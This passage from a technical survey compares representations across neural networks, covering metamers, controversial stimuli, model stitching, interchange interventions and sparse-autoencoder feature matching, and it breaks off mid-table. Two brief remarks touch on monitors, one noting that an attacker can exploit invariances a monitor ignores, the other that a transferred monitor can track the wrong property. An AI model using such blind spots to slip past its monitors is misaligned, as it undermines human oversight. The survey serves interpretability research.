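Recognition is a looser test than STIR because a second network might assign a metamer to the right class even though its activations are very different from those for the original. But the recognition test allows comparisons with people, whose internal activations nobody can measure in enough detail.

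#### Metamers for several networks at once

If invariances peculiar to one network make its metamers unrecognisable, an image that several networks represent like the original should be easier to recognise. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted each image for a few steps on one network at a time, rotating through the group. Late-layer metamers for four convolutional networks remained recognisable, while those for a single network did not.

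This fits the explanation but isn't conclusive, because an image that has to match four sets of activations has less freedom to differ from the original, whatever the networks have in common. The method also failed for vision transformers. The images it produced were hard to recognise for both ordinary and robust transformers, though only those for robust transformers looked natural.

*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, of 80 image classifiers from 15 families of designs. The researchers fitted each classifier to predict people's brain responses to photographs, then made metamers that kept the predictions of a whole family nearly constant. They measured errors on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average difference between predictions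 for two unrelated photographs. Metamers made for one family had an average error of 0.09 for that family and 0.41 for the others.

They then modelled the score T for metamers made with family F and tested on family G as

T = μ + r(F) + c(G) + R(F, G)

Here μ is the overall average, r(F) is how well F's metamers generally transfer, and c(G) is how well G generally does with metamers from other families. Only R(F, G) is specific to the pair. Together, r and c accounted for 83% of the variation in pairs' scores averaged over both directions, and for 91% of the difference between directions. So a good score for two families mostly reflects how each does in general. Like the constant network, a family that ignores a lot will do well with almost any partner. R(F, G) was still reproducible, and including it reduced the error of predictions for new images by 6.4%. Because Ono and colleagues compared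 predicted brain responses, their networks may differ more in what they ignore than these figures indicate.

### Images that divide two networks

Researchers can also search directly for disagreement. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images that two networks confidently assign to different classes. If network A should find a 3 and network B a 7, they adjust the pixels to maximise

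min{p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3)}

where p_A(3) is the probability, according to A, that the image contains a 3. The score is high only if all four terms are high. When a search succeeds, at least one of the networks must be wrong. When the two networks associate exactly the same images with each digit, no search can succeed.

Golan and colleagues tried this on nine networks that read handwritten digits. Most had learned only to label images, and pairs of these produced images that looked meaningless to people. Others were generative, meaning that they also modeled what images of each digit look like. When a pair included a generative network, the image usually looked like the digit that the generative network had identified. Thirty people then rated 820 images. The network that best predicted their ratings was generative, but it predicted a person's ratings less well than the other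 people's ratings did.

Nanda and colleagues used a similar search to measure how far an image must move before two networks respond differently to the change. On average, the distance was about 8.6 for two ordinary networks and 16 to 17 for two adversarially trained ones, which agrees with the STIR scores.

For the mixed pair, a distance of 7.4 was enough to find a change that the adversarially trained network ignored and the ordinary one registered, while the reverse took 19.3. STIR had given the opposite result, with the ordinary network sharing more of its partner's invariances than the reverse. One likely reason is that this search stays close to the photographs, where adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes, while STIR starts from random pixels and can end up much further away. Which network ignores more changes may therefore depend on how far from the photographs we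 search.

### Do such strange images matter?

Networks are never trained on images like these and rarely receive them in use, so if two networks agree about photographs, their disagreement about noise may seem irrelevant.

Golan and colleagues reply that ordinary images can hide a difference in mechanism. They imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. This works because owners photograph pets with their phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On similar photographs, this network could be as accurate as one that recognises the animals. This is a good argument for testing unusual images, but they needn't be noise. A phone picture of a wolf would be enough to reveal the difference, and the searches that start from a photograph of something else come closer to that kind of image.

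How much the objection matters depends on what the match is for. Someone who wants to explain how a network handles everyday photographs can give little weight to noise. But a monitor may face an attacker who designs inputs to get past it, and the attacker may use an invariance that never shows up in ordinary data.

A network may represent an enormous number of images alike, and each search finds only some of them. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not sample metamers evenly. When they made the search favour smooth images, the metamers became easier to recognise, though not as easy as those from adversarially trained networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search that doesn't use gradients and finds images much further from the original than metamers are. Other networks still recognise these images far more often than they recognise metamers when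 both are generated from the late layers of ordinary networks. The same layer therefore ignores some changes that make an image unrecognisable and some larger changes that don't. A STIR score is an average over the images that one search finds, so another search could give a different score for the same two networks.

### Almost identical

Exact matches are hard to achieve, so all these searches accept activations that are nearly equal. Small differences can add up, so "almost identical" is not transitive. It is also slightly asymmetric, because the searches divide the difference by the original image's activations. If δ is 0.1, an activation of 1.00 is close enough to an original activation of 1.105, but 1.105 is not close enough to an original activation of 1.00.

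Sharing invariances approximately isn't transitive either. When the sharing is exact, if network 2's activations are a function of network 1's, and network 3's are a function of network 2's, then network 3's are also a function of network 1's. This can fail when small differences are tolerated, because each network may magnify differences that were small enough to ignore in the previous one.

The tolerance also makes the result depend on the scale of individual units. Suppose two images give a layer the activations (1, 0.01) and (1, 0.03). The relative difference is about 2%, so the images count as nearly identical. At a ReLU layer, we can make the second unit's activations 100 times larger without changing the network's function. The activations become (1, 1) and (1, 3), with a relative difference of 141%. Two networks that differ only in this way have exactly the same invariances, but STIR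 could still give them a low score.

### Changes chosen in advance

Researchers can also choose changes that people understand, such as rotating or recolouring an image, instead of letting a network determine them. Such changes work well for single units. Besides the curve detectors in ten orientations, Olah and colleagues found many families of units in InceptionV1 that each detect transformed copies of one feature. Circle detectors come in different sizes, mostly in different layers. Some units detect one colour surrounded by the opposite colour, with variants for different hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies are rarer but mirror images are common, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts.

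Two copies of a feature have the same kind of invariances, though not the same ones. Suppose f₁ detects long horizontal lines and f₂ detects long vertical ones, so that f₂(x) = f₁(gx), where g turns the image by a quarter-turn. If a change t leaves f₁ alone, then g⁻¹tg leaves f₂ alone:

f₂(g⁻¹tgx) = f₁(tgx) = f₁(gx) = f₂(x)

For example, f₁ ignores a small sideways shift. Turning the image 90 degrees, shifting it sideways and turning it back is the same as shifting it up or down, which f₂ ignores. This is Klein's rule for transferring a transformation from one space to another. If we match features by the kind of change they ignore, all the line detectors fall into one group, and we have to specify the direction to tell them apart.

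Some invariances appear only when two changes are made together, so testing one change at a time would miss them. InceptionV1 has units that detect one colour on one side and the opposite colour on the other. Swapping the colours changes such a unit's response, and so does turning the image upside down, but doing both restores the original pattern.

Families can also match between networks when their members don't. Olah and colleagues trained another network, roughly modelled on InceptionV1, whose design forced half its units to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly, but it learned its own versions of several of InceptionV1's families, including the curve detectors. If both families are evenly spaced, InceptionV1's ten curve detectors are 36 degrees apart and the new network's sixteen are 22.5 degrees apart. If we line up one detector from each, the only other pair that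 lines up is half a turn away. InceptionV1's other eight detectors have no exact counterpart, although both networks detect curves in every direction.

Some families come from transformations less simple than rotation. Olah and colleagues also found versions of the same dog-head detector for short and long snouts, and families with a member missing. No simple rule can turn every photograph of a short snout into one of a long snout, so a test has to rely on examples.

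Text raises this difficulty more often. Gradient descent can make a pixel slightly darker, but it can't change a word by a small amount. The nearest equivalents of a rotated photograph are paraphrases and translations, which change the words but are supposed to keep the meaning. Researchers can use them to test whether two language models both ignore a change of wording, but they first have to decide which wordings are equivalent. "The glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty" describe the same amount of water, but a feature that tracks the speaker's mood should distinguish them.

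## Can one network's representation do the work of another's?

Instead of scoring two representations, researchers can feed one network's activations into the other and see whether it still works. This is called stitching. They cut two trained networks at some layer, keep the layers before the cut from the first network (the sender) and those after it from the second (the receiver), and join them with a fitted map. For an input x, the stitched network outputs

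r(S(a(x)))

where a(x) is the sender's activation vector, S is the alignment map, known as the stitching layer, and r stands for the receiver's later layers. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The score is usually the accuracy of the stitched network divided by the accuracy of the receiver on its own.

S has to be simple, since a powerful map could solve the task by itself. Most researchers use an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In convolutional networks, which have an activation vector for each position in the image, the same affine map applies at every position.

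### Two ways to fit the layer

Direct matching ignores the task. It brings the sender's activations as close as possible to b(x), the activations the receiver would have had for the same input:

minimise the average of ‖S(a(x)) − b(x)‖

Task loss matching ignores b(x) and makes the final answers as good as possible:

minimise the average of loss(r(S(a(x))), correct answer)

Direct matching and task loss matching can give very different maps, even for the two-pixel networks A and B. B's activations are always A's, swapped and doubled, so direct matching gives S(h₁, h₂) = (2h₂, 2h₁), which maps (0.7, 0) to (0, 1.4). For task loss matching, any map that makes B output h₁ + h₂ works, including S(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ + h₂, h₁ + h₂). This maps (0.7, 0) to (0.7, 0.7), and B then gives the correct output, ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.7. But no image gives B these activations, because its two units are never active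 together.

### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the stitching layer in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They trained this layer on the task to connect the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. The combined networks were often nearly as accurate as the originals. When the connection was at an early layer, this could be true even if the first network had learned a different task.

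In 2021 two groups independently used stitching to measure similarity. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, successfully stitched networks of very different designs, such as a transformer and a residual network. They proposed the "Anna Karenina" hypothesis, that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. With task loss matching, stitched ResNet-20 networks were nearly as accurate as the receiver at most layers, and even the worst stitches kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did worse, and at several layers the stitched network failed altogether.

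Csiszárik and colleagues also found that a good stitch need not reproduce the receiver's activations. When they started from the direct match and trained it further on the task, the stitched network improved, but CKA between the stitched activations and the receiver's own fell. They then stitched a network to itself with a map that initially changed nothing, and trained the map to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed.

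In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez and colleagues found that they could feed the output of a sender's late layers into much earlier layers of a receiver and still get high accuracy, although early and late layers are supposed to do different jobs. Even so, they thought that two representations must encode similar information in some sense if networks can use them for similar purposes.

Stitching is also a practical way to combine networks, even ones with very different designs. In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) joined the early layers of a ResNet-50 to the later layers of a Swin-Tiny, a kind of vision transformer. The hybrid lost almost no accuracy on ImageNet.

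Some methods don't need a fitted layer. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses relative representations, which describe each input by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of reference inputs. If similarity is measured by the angle between activation vectors, rotating the whole space leaves the relative representation unchanged. Later layers trained on one network's relative representation can therefore use another's without further training. On a graph classification task, this swap did not reduce accuracy.

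### Stitching colours, birdsong and noise

Do such successes show that the sender and receiver use the same information? Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks that they knew to use different information. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained classifiers on four versions of the images:

- In Correlated, each digit always has the same background colour, so either one gives away the class.
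- In Digit, the colours are random and the class is the digit.
- In Colour, the digits are random and the class is the colour.
- In Colour-Only, there is no digit and the class is the colour.

The network trained on Digit served as the receiver, and the researchers fitted and tested each stitch on Correlated images. Every sender passed at every layer, and the stitched networks were more accurate than the receiver on its own. Even the Colour-Only network passed, and it was trained on images without digits.

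A network that has learned only colours might still pass on some information about shapes, and the stitch might use it. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by removing the digits from the test as well. They fitted and tested the stitch on plain coloured images, with each colour representing a class, using a receiver that had learned greyscale digits. The receiver classified digits with 99.0% accuracy, and the stitched network classified colours with 100% accuracy wherever they made the cut.

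Next they replaced the sender's activations with artificial ones. They picked a random vector for each of the ten classes and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. This "clustered noise" was also fully compatible with the receiver.

They then repeated the tests with larger networks and harder tasks. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture, so one comparison used a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, where texture no longer indicates the class and the network has to use shape. Another receiver identified ten bird species from images of the sound frequencies in their songs.

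| Sender | Receiver | Cut before block 1 | Cut before block 3 | Cut before final layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | Birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |

The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The tasks differ in difficulty, so a stitched network that beats this figure isn't necessarily better than the receiver. But by the usual standard, the birdsong classifier is compatible with a network that recognises objects in photographs, at least just before the final layer.

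A further experiment uses only one network, which avoids any dispute over how different two of these networks really are. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the stitch to make the answer one too high, so that the network classified a 7 as an 8. This worked well, especially at later layers, even though the network's activations for a 7 must differ from those for an 8 for it to tell them apart.

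They got similar results with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. When they joined the compressing half of a network trained on pictures of clothes to the rebuilding half of one trained on digits, the combined network turned clothes into shapes that looked like digits.

### Why clusters are enough

Suppose the sender's activations for ten classes form ten tight clusters with centres m₁, …, m₁₀. For each class k, choose an activation vector tₖ that the receiver's later layers assign to that class. If no centre is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix S satisfies

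S mₖ = tₖ for every k from 1 to 10

A layer with hundreds of units has plenty of room for ten such centres. The activations near mₖ then land near tₖ, and the receiver gives the right answer. This works whether the clusters come from photographs, birdsong or a random number generator. We can also assign the tₖ to the centres in a different order, which is how the receiver can label a 7 as an 8.

The argument applies most directly just before the final layer, where a good classifier has usually gathered each class into a cluster. Most of the stitches in the table also do best there. Smith and colleagues tested the explanation by adding more noise to their artificial clusters, and the stitched network's accuracy fell as the clusters began to overlap.

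A successful stitch therefore shows that the sender separates the classes and that, for each answer, some activations make the receiver give it. We could learn the first from the sender's accuracy, and the second is true of any working classifier. This weakens the evidence for the Anna Karenina hypothesis, which rests on stitching. It matters less for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on nearest neighbours and used stitching only as supporting evidence.

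A failed stitch is hard to interpret too. The network trained on Stylized ImageNet may have failed as a sender because it had learned its own task less well, or because 20 passes through the data were too few to find a good map.

### Matching activations instead of answers

If the receiver's later layers accept activations they would never normally get, one remedy is to allow only activations similar to the usual ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue for direct matching on these grounds. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they then looked for the most similar layer in the same network, which should be the layer itself. Direct matching, CKA and Procrustes always identified the correct layer. Task loss matching did so for 64% of the ResNet layers and 24% of the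 transformer layers, even though its training started from the direct match.

Balogh and Jelasity also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on ResNets with different seeds. Task loss matching found the right layer 35% of the time, and direct matching found it 66% of the time. When they scored direct matches by the remaining distance between activations instead of by accuracy, direct matching rose to 93%, close to CKA's 96%. On transformers, every measure did badly, and CKA was the best at 35%.

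To find the cause, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from abnormal ones. For most pairs of layers, the detector could almost perfectly distinguish the activations produced by task loss matching from normal ones. These activations were like (0.7, 0.7) in network B, which gives the right output but never occurs naturally. When direct matching gave high accuracy, by contrast, the stitched activations looked normal. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching useful for showing that two representations are *not* similar, because failing such an easy test is evidence of a difference. That is reasonable if the search for a map was thorough.

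Direct matching can be too strict, because it counts every difference in the activations, including differences that the receiver's later layers ignore. Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed a compromise called functional latent alignment. It compares the stitched network with the receiver at the cut and at later layers up to the last hidden one:

minimise the average of Σ cₗ ‖uₗ(x) − bₗ(x)‖ / ‖bₗ(x)‖

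Here uₗ(x) and bₗ(x) are the activations at layer l in the stitched network and in the receiver alone. The weights cₗ add up to 1 and are equal by default. A difference counts at every layer where it persists, so one that the next layer removes counts only once.

Neither method solves the problem that Smith and colleagues found. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender on CIFAR-10 photographs with added coloured pixels that indicated the class. Without the pixels, it did barely better than chance. They stitched it into an ordinary classifier, using photographs with the pixels so that both networks had the information they relied on. At the deepest layers, direct matching and functional latent alignment both gave high scores, as did task loss matching. This makes sense if the receiver's activations there depend mostly on the class, because a simple map could then predict them from the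 sender's activations, which also reveal the class.

### What information does a stitch measure?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, worked out what task loss matching measures. They use cross-entropy, a standard loss that is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. Let L_stitched be the lowest loss that any permitted stitching layer achieves, and L_own the loss of the receiver with its own activations. Then

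usable information that the receiver's representation adds = max(0, L_stitched − L_own)

If this is zero, the sender's representation contains everything the receiver's later layers need for the answer. Information is "usable" if the permitted maps can extract it, so the result depends on which maps we permit. A later theorem shows that the comparison can become trivial if we permit any map.

The result can also depend on the direction. For example, an earlier layer may be able to replace a later one but not the reverse, because the network has discarded information in between. Almudévar and Ortega therefore take the lower of the two scores:

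min(accuracy of A→B / accuracy of B, accuracy of B→A / accuracy of A)

They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, and the two directions often gave quite different scores.

Two networks can get perfect scores when stitched in both directions and still encode different things. In the earlier example of two polynomial networks, the first has the single unit x₁² − x₂², and the second has units x₁² and x₂² and subtracts them at the end. The map S(h) = (h, 0) stitches the first into the second, and S(h₁, h₂) = h₁ − h₂ stitches the second into the first. Both stitched networks are correct for every image. For brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.2, the second network has activations (0.81, 0.04) on its own and (0.77, 0) when stitched, and it outputs 0.77 either way. But the second network's own activations include x₁², which can't be recovered from the first network's activations.

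Almudévar and Ortega call these networks functionally similar with respect to the output. Representational similarity also requires that we can reconstruct each network's activations from the other's. They measure this by the share of variance that the best permitted map explains, again using the lower score of the two directions. When the permitted maps were rotations with rescaling, CKA and RSA tracked this score closely in networks without convolutions, with R² of 0.94 for CKA and 0.91 for RSA.

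They assume that combining permitted maps always gives another permitted map. Under that assumption, they prove that two representations are functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input if permitted maps can perfectly reconstruct each from the other. The converse is false, as the polynomial networks show, and many pairs of trained layers also had high functional similarity but low representational similarity. Functional similarity also depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, the same layers were almost always at least as similar for predicting the group as for predicting the class.

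On this account, stitching a colour network into a digit network is not paradoxical. When colour and digit always go together, both networks have the same information about the class, so they are equivalent for that task on those images. This does not mean that they respond to the same property of the image.

### Do inputs alike to the sender look alike to the receiver?

To tell such networks apart, we need images in which the two properties vary separately. Athanasiadis and colleagues use the sender to find these images, with the same kind of search as STIR. For each training photograph x, the search finds an image x′ that the sender represents almost identically. They then fit the stitch to the new images, with the receiver's response to x′ as the target, and test it on ordinary photographs. They call this invariance-aware stitching.

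The sender's activations are almost the same for x′ as for x, so the stitching layer receives nearly the same input and only the target can change. If the receiver also responds to x′ as it does to x, the target stays the same and the stitch works as well as before. Otherwise, the stitching layer learns a relation that doesn't hold for ordinary photographs.

The earlier networks with the single features f = x₁ − x₂ and h = x₁ show how this works. In the original test images the right pixel was always 0.2, so direct matching from f to h finds the perfect stitch h = f + 0.2. The replacement images had the same values of f, namely 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but their values of h were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. The best straight line through these points is

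h = 0.95 − 0.5f

On the original images, this line predicts 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but the receiver's own values are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the stitch now slopes in the wrong direction.

The targets have to come from the receiver. If the researchers used the correct labels instead, they would give x′ the same label as x, and the comparison would leave out the receiver's response to x′. Direct matching, functional latent alignment and matching the receiver's final outputs all take their targets from the receiver.

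To score a stitch, Athanasiadis and colleagues compare probabilities as well as the most likely class. If the receiver alone gives the classes probabilities p and the stitched network gives them probabilities q, their agreement is

p·q / max(p·p, q·q)

For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4), this is 0.58/0.82, or about 0.71, even though both networks favour the first class.

Four ResNet-18 networks (the senders) were each stitched into one CIFAR-10 classifier (the receiver) at nine places. The senders were the receiver itself, a network with a different seed, a network that had learned its features without labels, and the network that relied on coloured pixels. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at the deep layers for all four. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement dropped more steeply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and for the pixel network it soon fell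 to chance. Fitting the stitch to the correct labels on the same synthetic images gave high agreement, so the images still contained enough information to classify.

A stitching layer can also pick up information that neither network has learned to use. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 classifier, and added pixels that reveal the class only to the images used to fit and test the stitch. They measured how much the stitch relied on these pixels by comparing its agreement before and after they swapped the pixel patterns between classes. Ordinary stitches relied on the pixels regardless of the fitting method. The difference in agreement was much smaller for invariance-aware stitches, and often close to zero.

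Invariance-aware stitching showed clear differences between adversarially trained (robust) networks and ordinary ones, whereas a 2023 study by Balogh and Jelasity, using task loss matching, had found them functionally similar. Under the new test, pairs of robust networks were the most similar, which agrees with the STIR scores of Nanda and colleagues.

These results depend on finding a good map. On a larger vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the version that matches final outputs scored badly even when the researchers stitched the network to itself, though leaving the activations unchanged would have been a perfect map. A low score there may therefore mean only that the search failed. There is also no independent measure of true similarity, so Athanasiadis and colleagues judged the method by whether it agreed with intuition. That intuition is well founded for the pixel network,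 which hardly works on ordinary photographs, but it is less clear how similar a network trained without labels should be.

Like STIR, the test is one-sided, so a sender that ignores almost nothing can pass even if the receiver ignores a great deal. Running the test in both directions would reveal the difference.

### Exchanging only the part that matters

All forms of stitching replace the receiver's whole activation vector at the cut, while an interchange intervention replaces only part of it. Suppose a network counts objects. We run it on a target input with seven objects and a source input with three. We then replace the part of the target activations that we think encodes the count with the same part of the source activations, and let the network continue. If we are right, the network behaves as though it had counted three objects, and everything else about the target stays the same.

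Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended this to exchanges between networks. The count may be spread over many units, so the method learns a rotation Q for each network, together with an overall scale, that gathers the relevant information into the first k coordinates. Let D be the matrix that keeps these coordinates and sets the rest to zero. To put information from network j into network i, we compute

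h_new = Qᵢ⁻¹[(I − D)Qᵢh_target + D Qⱼh_source]

and let network i continue from h_new. The formula rotates both vectors, takes the first k coordinates from the source and the rest from the target, and rotates the result back. If the networks have different sizes, D gains or loses rows to fit.

Suppose network 1 keeps the count in its first unit and something irrelevant in its second, while network 2 does the reverse. Then Q₁ can leave the units alone and Q₂ can swap them. If the target activations in network 1 are (7, 2) and the source activations in network 2 are (5, 3), the result is (3, 2), which combines the count from network 2 with the irrelevant value from network 1.

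Training adjusts all the rotations together so that each network behaves as it should after an exchange, whether between two networks or between two inputs to the same network. The score is the accuracy on new exchanges in the direction with the lowest accuracy. Comparing ten networks requires ten rotations, whereas stitching every network into every other requires 90 maps.

#### Networks that count

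Grant tested this mainly on small networks that had learned number tasks almost perfectly. In the basic task, a network reads between 1 and 20 symbols of three kinds, followed by a trigger symbol. It must then produce as many response symbols as it read before the trigger, and stop. Most of the networks were GRUs, which read one symbol at a time and update a vector of activations called the hidden state.

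Exchanging hidden states between GRUs with different seeds worked well in both directions. Exchanges between a GRU and a transformer mostly failed, although CKA and RSA indicated considerable similarity. The transformer recomputes the count from the earlier symbols at every step, so changing its hidden state at one step doesn't give it a new count to carry forward. For the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for each symbol, RSA understated the similarity, giving two GRUs a low score even though exchanges between them worked.

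Other GRUs learned variants of the task. Some had to give the count modulo 4 (the remainder after dividing by 4), and others rounded it to the nearest multiple of 3. Within each kind of network, Grant could find a part of the hidden state that behaved like a single number. But exchanging that part with networks trained on the basic task worked less well, so the networks represented numbers differently depending on the task, even though "encodes a number" would be a fair label for each of these parts.

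#### What stitching merges

Grant's exchanges between GRUs could transfer the behaviour with as few as four dimensions. Stitching was nearly perfect with a map of rank two, which passes on only two dimensions. But a stitch has two freedoms that an exchange lacks, so the smaller number doesn't mean that stitching found a more compact description of what the networks share.

One problem with stitching is that it can use information the sender itself ignores. In the earlier example, the network's first unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) but has an output weight of zero. A stitch can pass this unit's value to network B, where it affects the output, so the sender appears to share a feature that it never uses. Model Alignment Search also requires the exchanged information to work in the network it came from, and swapping this unit's value between two inputs to the sender doesn't change the sender's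 output.

The other freedom comes from replacing the whole vector. The stitch needs only one suitable activation vector for each behaviour and can leave out all other variation in the receiver's activations. An exchange replaces only some of the target's coordinates, and the network has to behave correctly whatever values the others have. Grant acknowledges that some irrelevant activity may still end up among the exchanged coordinates, and uses as few of them as possible to limit this.

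The method also works at least partly on larger networks. Grant fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to produce either toxic or harmless text. Toxic copies matched other toxic copies better than they matched harmless ones, but harmless copies matched both kinds about equally well. All the copies started from the same model, so much of what they share may come from that model.

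Model Alignment Search would probably still match Smith and colleagues' colour and digit networks. Part of each network's activations encodes the class, and exchanging that part should carry the source's answer into the target, whichever network is the source. This match is enough if we only want to steer the digit network towards a particular answer. But a digit monitor moved to the colour network would monitor colours instead.

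## Can individual features be paired one by one?

Model Alignment Search can find the part of each network that represents a count, but only because the researcher knows that both networks count. To compare networks without knowing what they have in common, researchers can list the features of each and look for pairs that match. They first tried this with single units.

### Pairing units

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet-style image classifiers from different seeds, with ImageNet accuracies all between 58.6% and 58.9%. They ran two networks on the same photographs and correlated each unit's activations with those of every unit in the same layer of the other network. Correlation is suitable for comparing ReLU layers because it ignores each unit's scale.

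They then chose partners by two rules. Under the best-match rule, each unit in the first network gets the unit with which it correlates most, even if another unit already has that partner. One-to-one assignment uses every unit once and makes the total correlation as high as possible. Suppose units a₁ and a₂ have these correlations with b₁ and b₂:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.3 |

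The best match for both a₁ and a₂ is b₁, but one-to-one assignment pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than the 0.9 + 0.3 from the other pairing.

In the first layer, the best matches had correlations from almost 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had nearly perfect counterparts and others did not. The two rules mostly agreed on the good matches. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six units for human faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching gives the sixth an almost unrelated partner. They concluded that the networks share some low-dimensional subspaces, although the units that span them differ.

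A unit without a partner may also be polysemantic, which is one reason why later researchers paired SAE features instead.

### What to compare

An SAE feature has an encoder direction, which largely determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the rebuilt activation vector. If two SAEs describe the same layer of the same network, researchers can compare these directions by cosine similarity. Two features with similar decoder directions change the rebuilt vector in nearly the same direction, but they may fire on different inputs. In an ordinary ReLU SAE, two features are the same function if their decoder directions, encoder directions and constants all match. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero, so whether a feature fires also depends on the entries of the other features.

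Matching features between two networks by raw cosine can pair the wrong ones, even in a simple case. Suppose network A has one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). Network B has the same two features, but its layer is rotated by 90 degrees, so they lie along (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A's second feature and B's first have a cosine of 1, although they are different features. Correlating activations on the same text would pair the features correctly, whatever their directions. But it would also wrongly match different features that happened to activate together on that text, such as detectors of fur and dogs.

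*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) describes each feature by the pieces of text on which it fires most strongly, weighted by how strongly it fires. The distance between two features is the least movement, in the network's activation space, that turns one weighted collection into the other. Two features can therefore be close without firing on exactly the same words. Multiplying a feature's activations by a constant doesn't change this distance. Because the method uses only the strongest activations, two features that differ in their weak responses can still look identical. Cao and colleagues developed it for features in different layers of one network, but it should also work for two networks that read the same text.

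None of these comparisons tests what a feature does to the output. Researchers can test this by removing each feature in a pair and comparing the effects, or by substituting one for the other. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, mention a benchmark that evaluates matching methods in these two ways. Most of the published percentages, however, come from comparing directions or activations.

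### One network, several dictionaries

If two SAEs trained on the same network learn different features, the difference can't come from the network. Comparing them is therefore a useful control for comparisons between networks.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed. They ran one-to-one assignment twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

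Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs of the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of these "orphans" were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of non-English words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Their mathematical explanation for the mismatch is that SAE training has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment can improve), and different starting weights lead to different optima.

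#### Which features come back?

If we compare only two SAEs, we can't tell whether a feature missing from one would also be missing from most others. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to that feature's was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match and unstable if at most 5% did. They found that 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

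Unstable features fired less often than stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but even then the SAE's reconstructions and the model's next-word predictions hardly worsened. Removing the stable features did much more harm. Automatically generated explanations of unstable features also tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the explanations of stable features.

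To check that SAEs don't produce stable features from just any data, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stability disappeared. Automatic explanations of features from the untrained network could still score well, so a high-scoring explanation is poor evidence that a feature will reappear.

Stability depends on the design of the SAE. The table below gives results for three designs on the same layer. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations, so 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector.

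| SAE design | Features active at a time | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
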